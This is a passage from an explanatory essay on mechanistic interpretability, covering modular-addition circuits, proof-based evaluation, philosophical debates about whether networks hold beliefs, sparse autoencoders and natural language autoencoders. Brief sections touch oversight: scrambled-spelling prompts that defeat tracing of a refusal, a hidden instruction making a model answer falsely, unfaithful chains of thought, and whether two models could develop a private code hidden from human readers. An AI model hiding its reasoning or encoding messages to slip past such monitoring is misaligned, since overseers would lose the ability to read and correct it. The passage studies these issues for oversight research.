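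Networks can carry out the second step in at least two ways. Nanda's network multiplied the coordinates of the two points, a method called the "clock" algorithm. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a different method, the "pizza" algorithm, in transformers with constant attention. These networks average the two points, which gives a point at angle k(a+b)/2, half the angle required. The MLP layer then doubles the angle. Zhong's team confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every possible input, but this doesn't explain how the MLP does it.

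Yip and colleagues explained how. Each unit receives a wave, cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ), where the shift φ differs from unit to unit. The ReLU cuts off the negative half of the wave. A wave clipped in this way is no longer a pure wave and contains, among other things, a component with twice the frequency. The unit then contributes to each answer c with a weight proportional to cos(kc + 2φ), and this weighting picks out the doubled component. If there were infinitely many units, with shifts spread evenly around the circle, their contributions would add up to an integral with a neat value:

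∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos k(a + b − c), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score from step 3, up to a constant. The real network has finitely many units, and each acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. In the main model, the sum of the rectangles was within 3% to 5% of the integral. The formula also predicts that the shift in a unit's output weights is twice the shift in its input, and the measured values fit a straight line almost perfectly.

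This description of the 512 units is short but incomplete. When Yip and colleagues compared the pizza formula with the model's actual scores, it accounted for 86% of their variation, while the simpler clock formula accounted for 98%. The difference came from a set of weaker waves, usually at twice a unit's main frequency. These waves make up for the weak scores that the pizza method gives when the two input points lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre. The researchers also examined the third-strongest waves, where they found a regular pattern in one special case, and the fourth-strongest, where they found none.

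The account also fits some models better than others. In 100 of 151 models trained from different random starting points, each unit's input and output had the same main frequency, as in the account. Another 27 models had fewer than ten exceptions. A description of one network may therefore not hold for another that performs the same task equally well.

### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

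*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs to measure how much work an explanation like this saves. Each proof shows that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. One way to prove this is to run the network on every input and count the correct answers, which requires no understanding of the network but makes the proof as long as possible. If we know how the network works, we should be able to skip most of the cases. A good explanation should therefore yield a shorter proof, a better guarantee, or both.

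They tried this on a task called Max-of-K, with K set to 4, in which the network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, which were right 99.92% of the time on average. The explanation of how the transformers work is simple. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to.

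From parts of this explanation, the team built 102 proof strategies. Wherever a proof relies on a simplified picture of the network, it must assume that everything left out of the picture takes the most damaging values possible. Three of the strategies show the trade-off:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Quantities left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | about 1 billion | 99.9% |
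| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | about 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Also avoid checking all combinations of three numbers | about 2 million | about 8,000 | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the fact that, because of how attention works, a network that is right on the simpler inputs formed from a set of four numbers must also be right on the four numbers themselves. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowered the guarantee much more. Other strategies of about the same length as the third guaranteed only 28% accuracy, and some guaranteed almost none, although the networks they described were nearly perfect.

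*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) interprets the two measures as accuracy and simplicity, where improving one tends to worsen the other. This trade-off is steeper for some networks than for others. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for models that their explanation fitted more closely. This suggests that guarantees weaken partly because the explanation doesn't fit the network exactly.

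The most important obstacle found was the build-up of small errors with no discernible structure. The network's attention scores depend on a product of four matrices. This product is very close to the simple pattern "larger numbers get more attention", which is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would reduce the computation needed, and the actual error would still be small. But the proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of the four errors, which is orders of magnitude larger, so the guarantee becomes useless.

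A simpler case shows why this happens. Suppose that 10,000 parts of a network each contribute an error of +1 or −1. If the signs are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically around 100. A proof with no information about the signs must allow for a total of 10,000. Listing every sign would supply that information, but it would make the proof long again. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases no short explanation that a person could understand exists for why such errors stay small.

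If they are right, the obstacle to a complete description could remain even in a network whose main algorithm we understand. The algorithm would fit in a sentence, but the rest of the description would be a long list of numbers that happen to cancel. We could ignore the list for many purposes, and Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates seem reasonable for predicting ordinary behaviour, but they are less reassuring about rare inputs, for which the errors might not cancel.

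### From toy tasks to language models

The work on modular addition has the same gap between what is true and what researchers can prove. Yip and colleagues used their integral to bound the MLP's error without running the MLP on every input. The bounds for the four frequencies ranged from 48% to 70%, about ten to sixteen times the actual error. Any bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something, but they think the gap is this large because they don't fully understand how the rectangles' errors offset one another.

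Proofs can also help to choose between rival explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined networks that had learned to take two ways of rearranging five objects and find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had published different accounts of the algorithm such networks use. When Wu and colleagues tried to turn those accounts into proofs, neither gave a useful guarantee of the networks' accuracy. Their own account, which incorporates parts of both, guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time that checking every input would take.

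This is encouraging, given how many incompatible explanations Méloux and colleagues found for a network that computes XOR. A proof tests an explanation against the whole network and every input, so an explanation that omits something important will give a weak guarantee. But the saving is modest, and more than half of the networks fell short of the 95% guarantee. Mathematicians also had compact theories of modular addition and combining shuffles long before anyone trained a network on them. Much of what a language model does has no such theory, and some of it is recall of arbitrary facts, which, like the entries in a telephone directory, can't be reduced to a short rule.

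Researchers wrote all of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the process for language models, using a crosscoder, which is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that has a single dictionary of features for many layers at once. The proof follows the gap between the real activations and the crosscoder's version of them from layer to layer:

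error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error from this layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 3, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 590 after ten layers, even if no layer added error of its own. In experiments on a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories, the method gave informative bounds for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

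Much of the new error arises because features interact. When several features feed into the same ReLU unit, its output is generally not the sum of what each would have produced alone, so listing each feature's separate effect is not enough. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of a unit's total input from features. Penalising interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. This change should allow shorter proofs, but the errors are still too large for a useful guarantee about a full model.

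In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) analyzed GPT-2 one layer at a time and proved limits on how much its sparse autoencoders and transcoders can differ from it when the input changes slightly. The gap grew in later layers, and their method does not yet scale to the whole model.

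## Does a network contain anything propositional to describe?

The exact accounts in the previous section described quantities such as gaps, angles and clipped waves. Someone who oversees an AI system usually asks other questions, such as whether the system believes it is being tested or what it is trying to achieve. Those questions assume that a network holds something like beliefs and desires. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have debated that assumption since the 1980s, when the networks in question had a few dozen units.

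Propositions can describe something that contains no propositions. For example, "The pressure over Iceland is falling" is a true or false statement about air. If networks contain nothing propositional, we can still describe them in sentences, but those sentences will have to be about numbers and shapes. A sentence like "it believes that this is a test" may not refer to anything in the network.

### Rules that are nearly right

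In 1988 Smolensky argued that networks work at a finer grain than symbolic programs. A symbolic program has one symbol for a concept like *coffee*, while a network has a pattern across many units, each standing for a feature too small for people to think about consciously. He called the level of ordinary concepts conceptual and the level of the units subconceptual.

In his view, rules stated in ordinary concepts only approximate what the units do. Each connection acts as a soft constraint, a piece of evidence that other evidence can outweigh. Suppose a network classifies an animal as a bird when its features total more than 2, with feathers counting for 3, flying for 2 and fur for −2. The rule "anything with feathers is a bird" fits nearly every animal we would show it. But an animal with feathers and fur scores only 1, so the rule needs an exception for fur. If that animal also flies, it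 scores 3 and the network classifies it as a bird, so the exception needs its own exception for flying.

In this example we can write an exact rule: "It has feathers, and if it has fur, it also flies." The translations into rules and logic in the previous section show that exact symbolic descriptions exist for much larger networks too. So Smolensky's claim is best read as being about short rules in familiar concepts. With hundreds of small pieces of evidence, an exact rule could need a list of exceptions far longer than the sum it describes.

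Smolensky also explained why people put knowledge into rules. Many people can read a rule and check whether someone has applied it correctly, and a beginner can follow it without much experience. Anyone overseeing an AI system would want a description with the same advantages. But these are advantages of language, and they give us no reason to expect a network to be organised in a way that suits language.

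### Does systematic thought need symbols?

The best-known reply to such claims came in the same year. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, agreed that networks represent things. In their view, "subsymbolic" theories merely divide representations into thinner slices. They objected that networks lack structured symbols, and that thought requires them. The argument goes roughly like this:

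1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. Structured symbols explain this. If both thoughts consist of the same three parts, a mind that can build one has everything it needs to build the other.
3. Units linked by associations don't explain it. We could wire up a network that represents one of the two thoughts and has no way of representing the other.
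4. So if a network does think systematically, that must be because its units implement a system of symbols, in the way that a computer's transistors implement a word processor.

Giving the network one unit for "John as the lover" and another for "Mary as the beloved" doesn't help. The thought that Mary loves John would need two more units, and nothing in the network would show that "John as the lover" and "John as the beloved" are about the same man.

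In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) summarises the challenge as a dilemma for anyone who offers networks as an alternative to a language of thought (a hypothesised system of sentence-like internal symbols used in thinking). If networks can't explain systematic thought, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they are not an alternative to one.

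We can explain why a word processor moved a paragraph without mentioning transistors. If a network implemented symbols as cleanly as that, it would have an exact description at the level of its symbols. The argument's weak point is its third step, which shows only that networks don't have to be systematic. Training might still make them systematic through a mechanism that resembles neither loose association nor a word processor. Current language models handle "Mary loves John" easily, and we can look inside them to find out how.

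### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

A network might represent propositions without storing them separately. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that in everyday talk about beliefs we assume propositional modularity, the view that beliefs and desires are separate states that have meanings and can individually cause behaviour. For example, we find it sensible to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We also assume that one belief or desire can cause an action while another is inactive. If Alice wants to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and goes to the office, where she could do either, we assume there is a fact about which desire made her go.

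They then built a network that seemed to violate it. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and they trained it to classify 16 statements as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). They encoded each statement as 16 zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the property. The trained network classified all 16 statements correctly, as well as two it had not been trained on, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

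The network has 68 weights and five constant offsets, or 73 numbers. "Dogs have fur" sets eight inputs to 1, and inputs of 0 contribute nothing, so the network uses only 41 of these numbers to judge it. Judging "Dogs have paws" also takes 41 numbers, and 33 of them are the same. The network uses the other eight numbers from "Dogs have fur" to judge "Cats have fur" as well. So we can't point to any part of the network as the place where it stores the fact that dogs have fur.

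Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, on Network A's sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". In an ordinary database, the new fact would be one more entry. Network B differed from Network A in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new fact. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of adding the fact, since networks with different starting weights usually end up with different weights even when trained on the same data. But the overlap within Network A doesn't depend on this comparison.

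Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs don't exist, just as caloric, the fluid that scientists once identified with heat, doesn't exist. Smolensky preferred a comparison with physics, in which symbolic models relate to networks as classical mechanics relates to quantum mechanics. The choice of comparison matters because classical mechanics is still a good approximation, so symbolic models could be too. Ramsey and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is a judgment call. A theory can be badly wrong about things that exist, as astronomers before Copernicus were about the planets.

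They also considered several ways in which the network might have beliefs after all:

- The belief could be the pattern in the hidden units. "Dogs have fur" produces the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 in Network A. They reply that this pattern exists only while the network is processing the statement, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it.
- The belief could be the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. They reply that the same weights underlie all of these dispositions, so it makes no sense to say that one was at work and another idle.
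- There could be a hidden code. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, and yet someone who knows the system can delete that sentence alone. They concede that finding such a code in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but they see no reason to expect one.

Since then researchers have looked for something like the hidden code in language models. Chalmers describes a 2022 study in which Meng and colleagues traced the completion "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" to certain middle-layer activations of GPT-J, an open language model. Adjusting that layer made the model answer "Rome" and even advise tourists to fly there to see the tower. But the edit seems closer to a change in a one-way association than to an isolated change in the model's belief about where the tower is. A belief that the tower is in Rome would work in both directions, and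 in later tests the edited model did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower".

Another possible reply is that everyday talk about belief isn't about how beliefs are stored. Chalmers holds that a system can have propositional attitudes without a language of thought, and without belief and desire playing any basic role in how it is built. "Network A believes that dogs have fur" would then be a claim about what the network does, and a modest one, since the network can only judge statements. On this view, we can still say that the network has the belief, but we give up the idea that someone could find it by looking inside the network.

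### What a sentence drops from a picture

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) explains why a sentence can be true of a state and still leave out most of the information the state carries. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" and a photograph of the cup both carry the information that there is coffee in the cup. The sentence carries it in what Dretske calls digital form, because it carries no more specific information about the cup. The photograph carries it in analog form, because it can't show that there is coffee in the cup without also showing roughly how much there is, how dark it is and what the cup looks like.

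Converting information from analog to digital form discards some of it. In a simplified version of one of Dretske's examples, a speedometer can show 100 speeds, and an attached device sounds one of four tones, one for each quarter of the scale. If all speeds are equally likely, the needle carries about 6.6 bits of information and the tone carries two. Someone who hears the third tone knows the speed is between 50 and 74 but can't tell exactly what it is.

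Dretske considered this loss necessary for classification, because a system that keeps every detail has not yet treated two different things as the same. Having the concept *coffee*, for example, involves ignoring how much coffee there is.

An activation is like the photograph, and a description in words is like the tones. We could recover more detail by adding sentences such as "The cup is 73% full", but this is worth doing only if the rest of the network uses that detail. For instance, the pairwise description of the thirteen-unit network needed the sizes of the gaps only once we allowed values between 0 and 1.

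### Keeping a log of a network's thoughts

Chalmers thinks we should try to describe networks using propositional attitudes anyway, a project he calls propositional interpretability. His central challenge to researchers is thought logging, or building a system that takes the computational facts about a network and lists its attitudes over time. A very simple log for a chess program might include the goal of winning, a judgment held with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. He expects the project to take decades.

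A full log of a system's attitudes could be infinitely long. If a system believes that it is raining, it arguably also believes that either it is raining or Mars is made of cheese, and any other claim could replace the one about Mars. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at a given time, or only the most important ones.

To fill in the log, we need some way to decide what an internal state means. Philosophers have proposed two main kinds of evidence. One is information, or what the state correlates with in the world. The other is use, or what the state goes on to cause. Chalmers assesses current methods partly by which kind they rely on, and finds that none of them comes close to a thought log:

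- **Causal tracing**, the method behind the Eiffel Tower experiment, depends almost entirely on use. It needs many runs for every fact and can only test facts that someone has already thought of.
- **A probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from activations. It relies on information, and training it requires knowing the right answers in advance. In a 2023 study, Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to read the positions of the pieces from a network that had learned the board game Othello. They then altered the activations so that a black piece read as white, and the network's moves changed to suit. This adds evidence of use, but each proposition still needed its own probe.
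- **Sparse autoencoders** need no list of questions and so suit an open-ended log better. They mostly yield concepts, though, and it is out of the question that every proposition has its own dictionary entry. Some entries aren't even concepts. One in Claude 3 Sonnet was active when the model was being sycophantic, and a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.
- **Chains of thought**, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out, are already in sentences and may state goals and probabilities. They leave out a lot, can be false about the model's reasons, and exist only for models that reason in this way.

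Except for chains of thought, these methods reveal little about attitudes other than belief. A probe for what a network believes about a board game can be checked against the actual position of the pieces, but there is no comparable way to check a probe for what a network wants.

Chalmers concedes that some states aren't like sentences. A mouse, for example, has a map-like representation of the places it knows, and no sentence has the structure of a map. He counts such states as "generalized" propositional attitudes because they still present the world as being a certain way, and so can be accurate or inaccurate. To specify what they represent, a log might need a spatial structure or a set of possible situations instead of a sentence. Some propositions may not be expressible in any language we speak, and a log would need new notation for those. For perception, he suggests that a log might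 have to specify a colour mathematically, or somehow give the reader the experience itself.

These concessions make the position easier to defend but also weaker. If maps, sets of situations and mathematical specifications all count, then "the network has propositional attitudes" no longer implies that anyone could read them. Such a generous definition may also apply to too many things. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat has goals. Fodor and Pylyshyn joked that a river that wants to reach the sea must first want to get halfway there, then half of the remaining distance, and so on, which gives it a great many goals. In their view, people differ from rivers because people have states that represent goals and help to cause their behaviour.

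### Could two logs both be right?

A log of attitudes can describe two differently built networks in the same way. One network might store the fact that Paris is in France and have a general mechanism for working out "or". Another might store the same fact but lack the mechanism, and have memorised that the answer to "Is Paris in France or Spain?" is yes. Both are disposed to accept that Paris is in France or Spain, so both get the same entry. If someone edits the stored fact in each network to say that Paris is in Italy, the first will answer no and the second will still answer yes. We couldn't predict this difference from the log, because it doesn't record how each network reaches its answer.

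If the log covers only active attitudes, as Chalmers suggests, the two networks' logs would match until somebody asks the question. They may differ then, because one network would activate the fact about France on the way to its answer and the other might not. Chalmers also proposes extending the log to record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism that produced it. These extensions would solve the problem, but mostly by adding the kind of circuit description that a log of attitudes was supposed to make unnecessary.

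The opposite problem is that two different logs could fit the same network. This problem goes back to a thought experiment called radical interpretation, in which we have to work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and language from scratch. Suppose a delivery robot rates the burden of carrying a rain cover at 1, and takes the cover whenever the probability of rain times the damage from getting wet is greater than that. If it takes the cover today, it might give rain a probability of 0.2 and rate the damage at 10, or it might use 0.5 and 4, since the product is 2 either way. Offering the robot a bet on rain would tell us which pair is right only if we already knew how much it values winning when it rains.

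*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies this to thought logging. Even if an AI system is ideally rational, several incompatible sets of attitudes may explain its behaviour and internal organisation equally well. Then there would be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to record, and the log would partly reflect its designer's choices. According to the abstract, we must either find strict constraints that single out one set, or stop treating attitudes as whatever best makes sense of the system.

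We have more evidence about an AI system than about a stranger. Donald Davidson, who named radical interpretation in the 1970s, allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour, while David Lewis allowed every physical fact. For a network, we have nearly all the computational facts. If the robot computes a probability of rain as a separate quantity, we might find it, see whether it is 0.2 or 0.5, and change it to check whether other decisions about rain change too. This would rule out many interpretations, but it probably wouldn't always leave just one. Méloux and colleagues had access to every number in a tiny XOR network and still found tens of thousands of explanations that passed their tests.

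*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) is more pessimistic. It draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that no rule fixes how people apply a word, and that there are only "language games", the shared practices in which people learn and use it. Wittgenstein's example was the word "game", which covers chess, football and solitaire, though it is hard to name anything that all games have in common. Demichelis argues that if we can't state the rule by which we call something a wolf, we shouldn't expect to extract one from a network that learned from our examples, and that complete transparency is therefore unattainable.

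He adds a problem from W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit, and can't tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or its whiskers. The label "wolf" was similarly ambiguous for a classifier trained on photographs of wolves in snow, and the classifier learned to assign it largely by detecting snow.

The wolf example is less discouraging than it sounds, because we can show the classifier snow without a wolf and a wolf without snow and see which one it responds to. Such tests can't separate two meanings that go together in every possible case, but an overseer shouldn't worry much about a difference that never shows up. A network does contain rules if a rule can be any exact condition, since we wrote out sixteen for a network of thirteen units. The Wittgensteinian argument is much more convincing about rules in the vocabulary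 that people use to sort animals or games, which may not exist in the network or in us.

### Who lives where

Two discoveries about language models let us check these positions against actual mechanisms. One, mentioned in the first section, is that a model gives "Greg" and "Italy" some shared values when it reads that Greg lives in Italy. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt used this in 2024 to build propositional probes. As Chalmers explains, one probe detects names, another detects countries, and a third uses the shared values to pair them into statements.

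The shared values work like matching tags. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Alice lives in Laos, the activations are roughly

Greg + tag 1, Italy + tag 1, Alice + tag 2, Laos + tag 2

Earlier experiments by Feng and Steinhardt indicate that the model uses these tags, because changing them changes which country the model assigns to which person. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt trained their probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. When a hidden instruction led the model to answer falsely, the probes sometimes still recovered the information given in the text.

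This supports Fodor and Pylyshyn on one point. The model represents Greg in much the same way whatever country he is paired with, so if it can represent Greg in Italy, it can also represent Greg in Laos. That is a form of systematicity, and it comes from reusable parts. But the parts aren't joined into a sentence-like whole. "Greg" and "Italy" remain in separate vectors at separate positions in the text, and the researchers supplied the words "lives in". A tag records that two things belong together but not how, so the model must need more than a single shared tag to distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

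The finding mostly doesn't affect Ramsey and colleagues' argument, which was about long-term memory. The tags exist only while the model processes a text, when an overseer can read each pairing separately. How the model stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas is a separate question. The tags are encouraging for a thought log, but these probes could find only the kinds of names and places they had been trained to look for. Later tools, including the natural language autoencoder, don't have this restriction.

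### Counting the characters in a line

Sentences describe the other discovery less well. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line when it continues a text with lines of a fixed width. Suppose the lines are 50 characters wide and the current one has 44. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 53, so the model should start a new line. The model has to work out these numbers itself by adding up the characters in tokens of varying lengths.

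The model represents the current count as a position along a smooth, winding curve, which mathematicians call a manifold. As the count rises from 1 to 150, the relevant part of the activation moves along this curve, which lies almost entirely within six dimensions. The model represents the width of the line on a separate, similar curve. Attention heads in effect rotate one curve against the other to find out how much room is left.

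A circle gives a simplified picture of why rotation helps. Place the count *i* at an angle of 2*i* degrees and the line width *k* at 2*k* degrees. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results, which for two points on a circle of radius 1 gives the cosine of the angle between them. If the head first rotates the count by 2*d* degrees, the result is

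cos(2(*i* + *d* − *k*)°)

This is greatest when *k* − *i* = *d*, so the head responds most strongly when exactly *d* characters remain, without needing a separate rule for each combination of count and width. On a plain circle, the head would barely distinguish neighbouring distances, because the cosine falls only from 1 to 0.9994 when the remaining space is off by one character. The real curve bends through more dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts further apart, and the model combines several heads that respond to different distances.

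A dictionary of features divides this curve into pieces. The researchers found about ten features for the count, each active over a range of values that overlaps with its neighbours' ranges. Each feature is easy to label, for example as "around 40 characters into the line". But describing the mechanism with these features requires specifying how each count feature combines with each width feature. With ten of each, there are 100 pairs, and each pair also needs a strength because neighbouring features overlap. We can replace all 100 entries with the statement that the model rotates one curve against the other.

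This mechanism fits Smolensky's view, since the exact account is about continuous quantities and "the model checks whether the word fits" is a rough summary of it. Yet the position on the curve approximately encodes an ordinary proposition, "The line has 44 characters so far". So at least part of the content fits in a sentence, even though its format is a curve. Chalmers could log the count as a generalized attitude, preferably with a number and a margin of error.

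The model performs the kind of conversion that Dretske described. If the line width is 50 characters, the model starts a new line whether the next word would bring the current line to 53 characters or to 60. The log entry "the next word doesn't fit" records the result of that conversion and is enough to predict the line break. But we would need the geometry to predict what would happen if we moved the activation slightly along the curve.

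## How much of an activation survives translation into features or words?

The sentence "the next word doesn't fit" keeps only a small part of what Claude 3.5 Haiku's activation holds about the length of a line. Researchers can measure losses like this one. They translate an activation into features or words, rebuild the activation from the translation alone, and compare the result with the original. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

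FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and a typical one differed from the mean by 3 in the first and by 4 in the second. Guessing the mean would give a squared error of 9 + 16 = 25. A reconstruction that got the first number right and missed the second by 2 would have a squared error of 4, so its FVE would be 1 − 4/25 = 0.84.

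### What a dictionary of features misses

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a sum of a few entries from its dictionary, and the sum always differs somewhat from the activation. Larger dictionaries reduce this error, but Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that it seemed to be approaching a fixed level above zero.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this leftover error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They took about 247,000 activations from each of several small Google and Meta language models and subtracted the autoencoder's reconstruction from each one. Then they tried to predict the resulting error vectors from the activations with a linear formula. Results varied between autoencoders, but a formula could often predict about half of the variation in the error vectors and more than 90% of the variation in their size.

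A linear formula can only predict errors that are systematic. If a dictionary had no entry for some direction, for example, it would always drop the activation's component in that direction, and a formula that copied that component would predict the error perfectly. Engels and colleagues infer that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn large parts of the activation space. The formula doesn't help someone who has only the list of active features, because it needs the original activation as input.

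The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew. With the number of entries active at once held fixed, the rest of the error stayed about the same across dictionaries of very different sizes in the middle layers, and fell slightly in other layers. If this pattern continues, no dictionary of this kind will be exact, however large. Allowing more entries to be active at once reduced the error, but it also makes every description longer.

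The model uses the stubborn part of the error. When the researchers put the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the model and added one part of the error at a time, each part repaired the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The stubborn part also doesn't seem to consist mainly of features that a bigger dictionary would pick up. A new autoencoder trained on it left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, and the work covers one generation of autoencoders. Still, choosing the dictionary entries more carefully for each activation lowered the total error by only 3% to 5% and barely reduced the stubborn part.

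### Gaps in a map of the computation

Errors matter more when we chain features together to explain a whole computation. Ameisen and colleagues reported in March 2025 that their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, with about 235 active features per token. For a smaller 18-layer research model, 10 million features brought the error down to 11.5%. When they replaced all of the smaller model's MLP layers with features, it predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

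When researchers study a single prompt, they add error nodes to make up the difference, as they did for the Dallas prompt. Two scores measure how much of the resulting graph features and prompt words account for without these nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or the words of the prompt, averaged with more weight on the nodes that matter most. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that we can trace back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

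One example graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The replacement score should be lower because the explained fractions multiply along a chain. If 80% of the input has a known source at every step, we can account for 64% of the influence after two steps and 51% after three. Using a separate dictionary for each layer, which tends to produce longer chains, left completeness almost unchanged at 0.78 on the same prompt, but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

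These scores are for full graphs, which are too large to read. In a graph for another prompt, where the model completes an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes kept, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27.

Coverage can also be much worse on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. This gap matters because people who want to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts.

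Even perfect scores on the measures above would leave the translation from features into labels unchecked, because labels play no part in rebuilding the activation. Ameisen and colleagues write that labels are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when a feature is active. In their work on addition, they labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could catch this mistake because they could run every two-digit sum. There is no comparable complete set of inputs for testing features related to, say, refusing a request.

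### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, closes this loophole by making the text itself do the rebuilding. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

1. Take an activation from the model under study, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Scale it to length 1, which discards its overall magnitude.
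2. Give the activation to the verbalizer, which starts out as a copy of the same model. Its prompt asks it to describe a vector, and the activation takes the place of one word in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes a description of less than 500 tokens.
3. Give the description, and nothing else, to the reconstructor. This is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. A learned linear step turns its final internal state into a guess at the original activation.
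4. Compute the loss, which is the squared distance between the activation and the guess.

Plain copies of the model can't do this, because the verbalizer has never seen one of its own middle-layer activations in the place of a word and responds with nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They cut off snippets of text at random points and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, list the four or five features of each snippet that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

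The rest of the training uses the reconstruction loss, adjusting each of the reconstructor's weights slightly in whichever direction reduces it. This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its output is a series of words, which don't change smoothly as the weights change. The verbalizer instead learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation. Each description gets a higher reward the closer its reconstruction is to the original activation, and training makes the higher-reward descriptions more likely.

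This loss does not require the text to be readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the verbalizer drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers use both the warm start and a KL penalty to prevent this. KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it would have made just after the warm start (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*).

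After reinforcement learning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, the FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three smaller open models and reached about 0.75. The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes several times as much training as the last.

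### Could the text contain a code?

A high FVE would mean little if the two models had developed a private code that a human reader would miss. For example, a semicolon in the second line could mean that the text was about chemistry. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Together, these changes should break a code that depended on exact wording, punctuation or order.

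The FVE fell only slightly in each case, and the drop didn't grow as training went on. Cutting each description to two or three sentences reduced the FVE considerably, as did rewriting the description to remove contradictions. These larger drops may have grown late in training. The researchers don't count this as clear evidence of a code, because both changes also remove ordinary content.

Most of the recovered information seems to lie in what the words mean. But the verbalizer could also encode information in its choice of content. If it mentioned one particular king whenever a text had a formal tone, that mention would survive a paraphrase or translation, and the reconstructor could still infer the tone from it. The tests can't rule out that the contradictions the coherence rewrite removed included signals of this kind.

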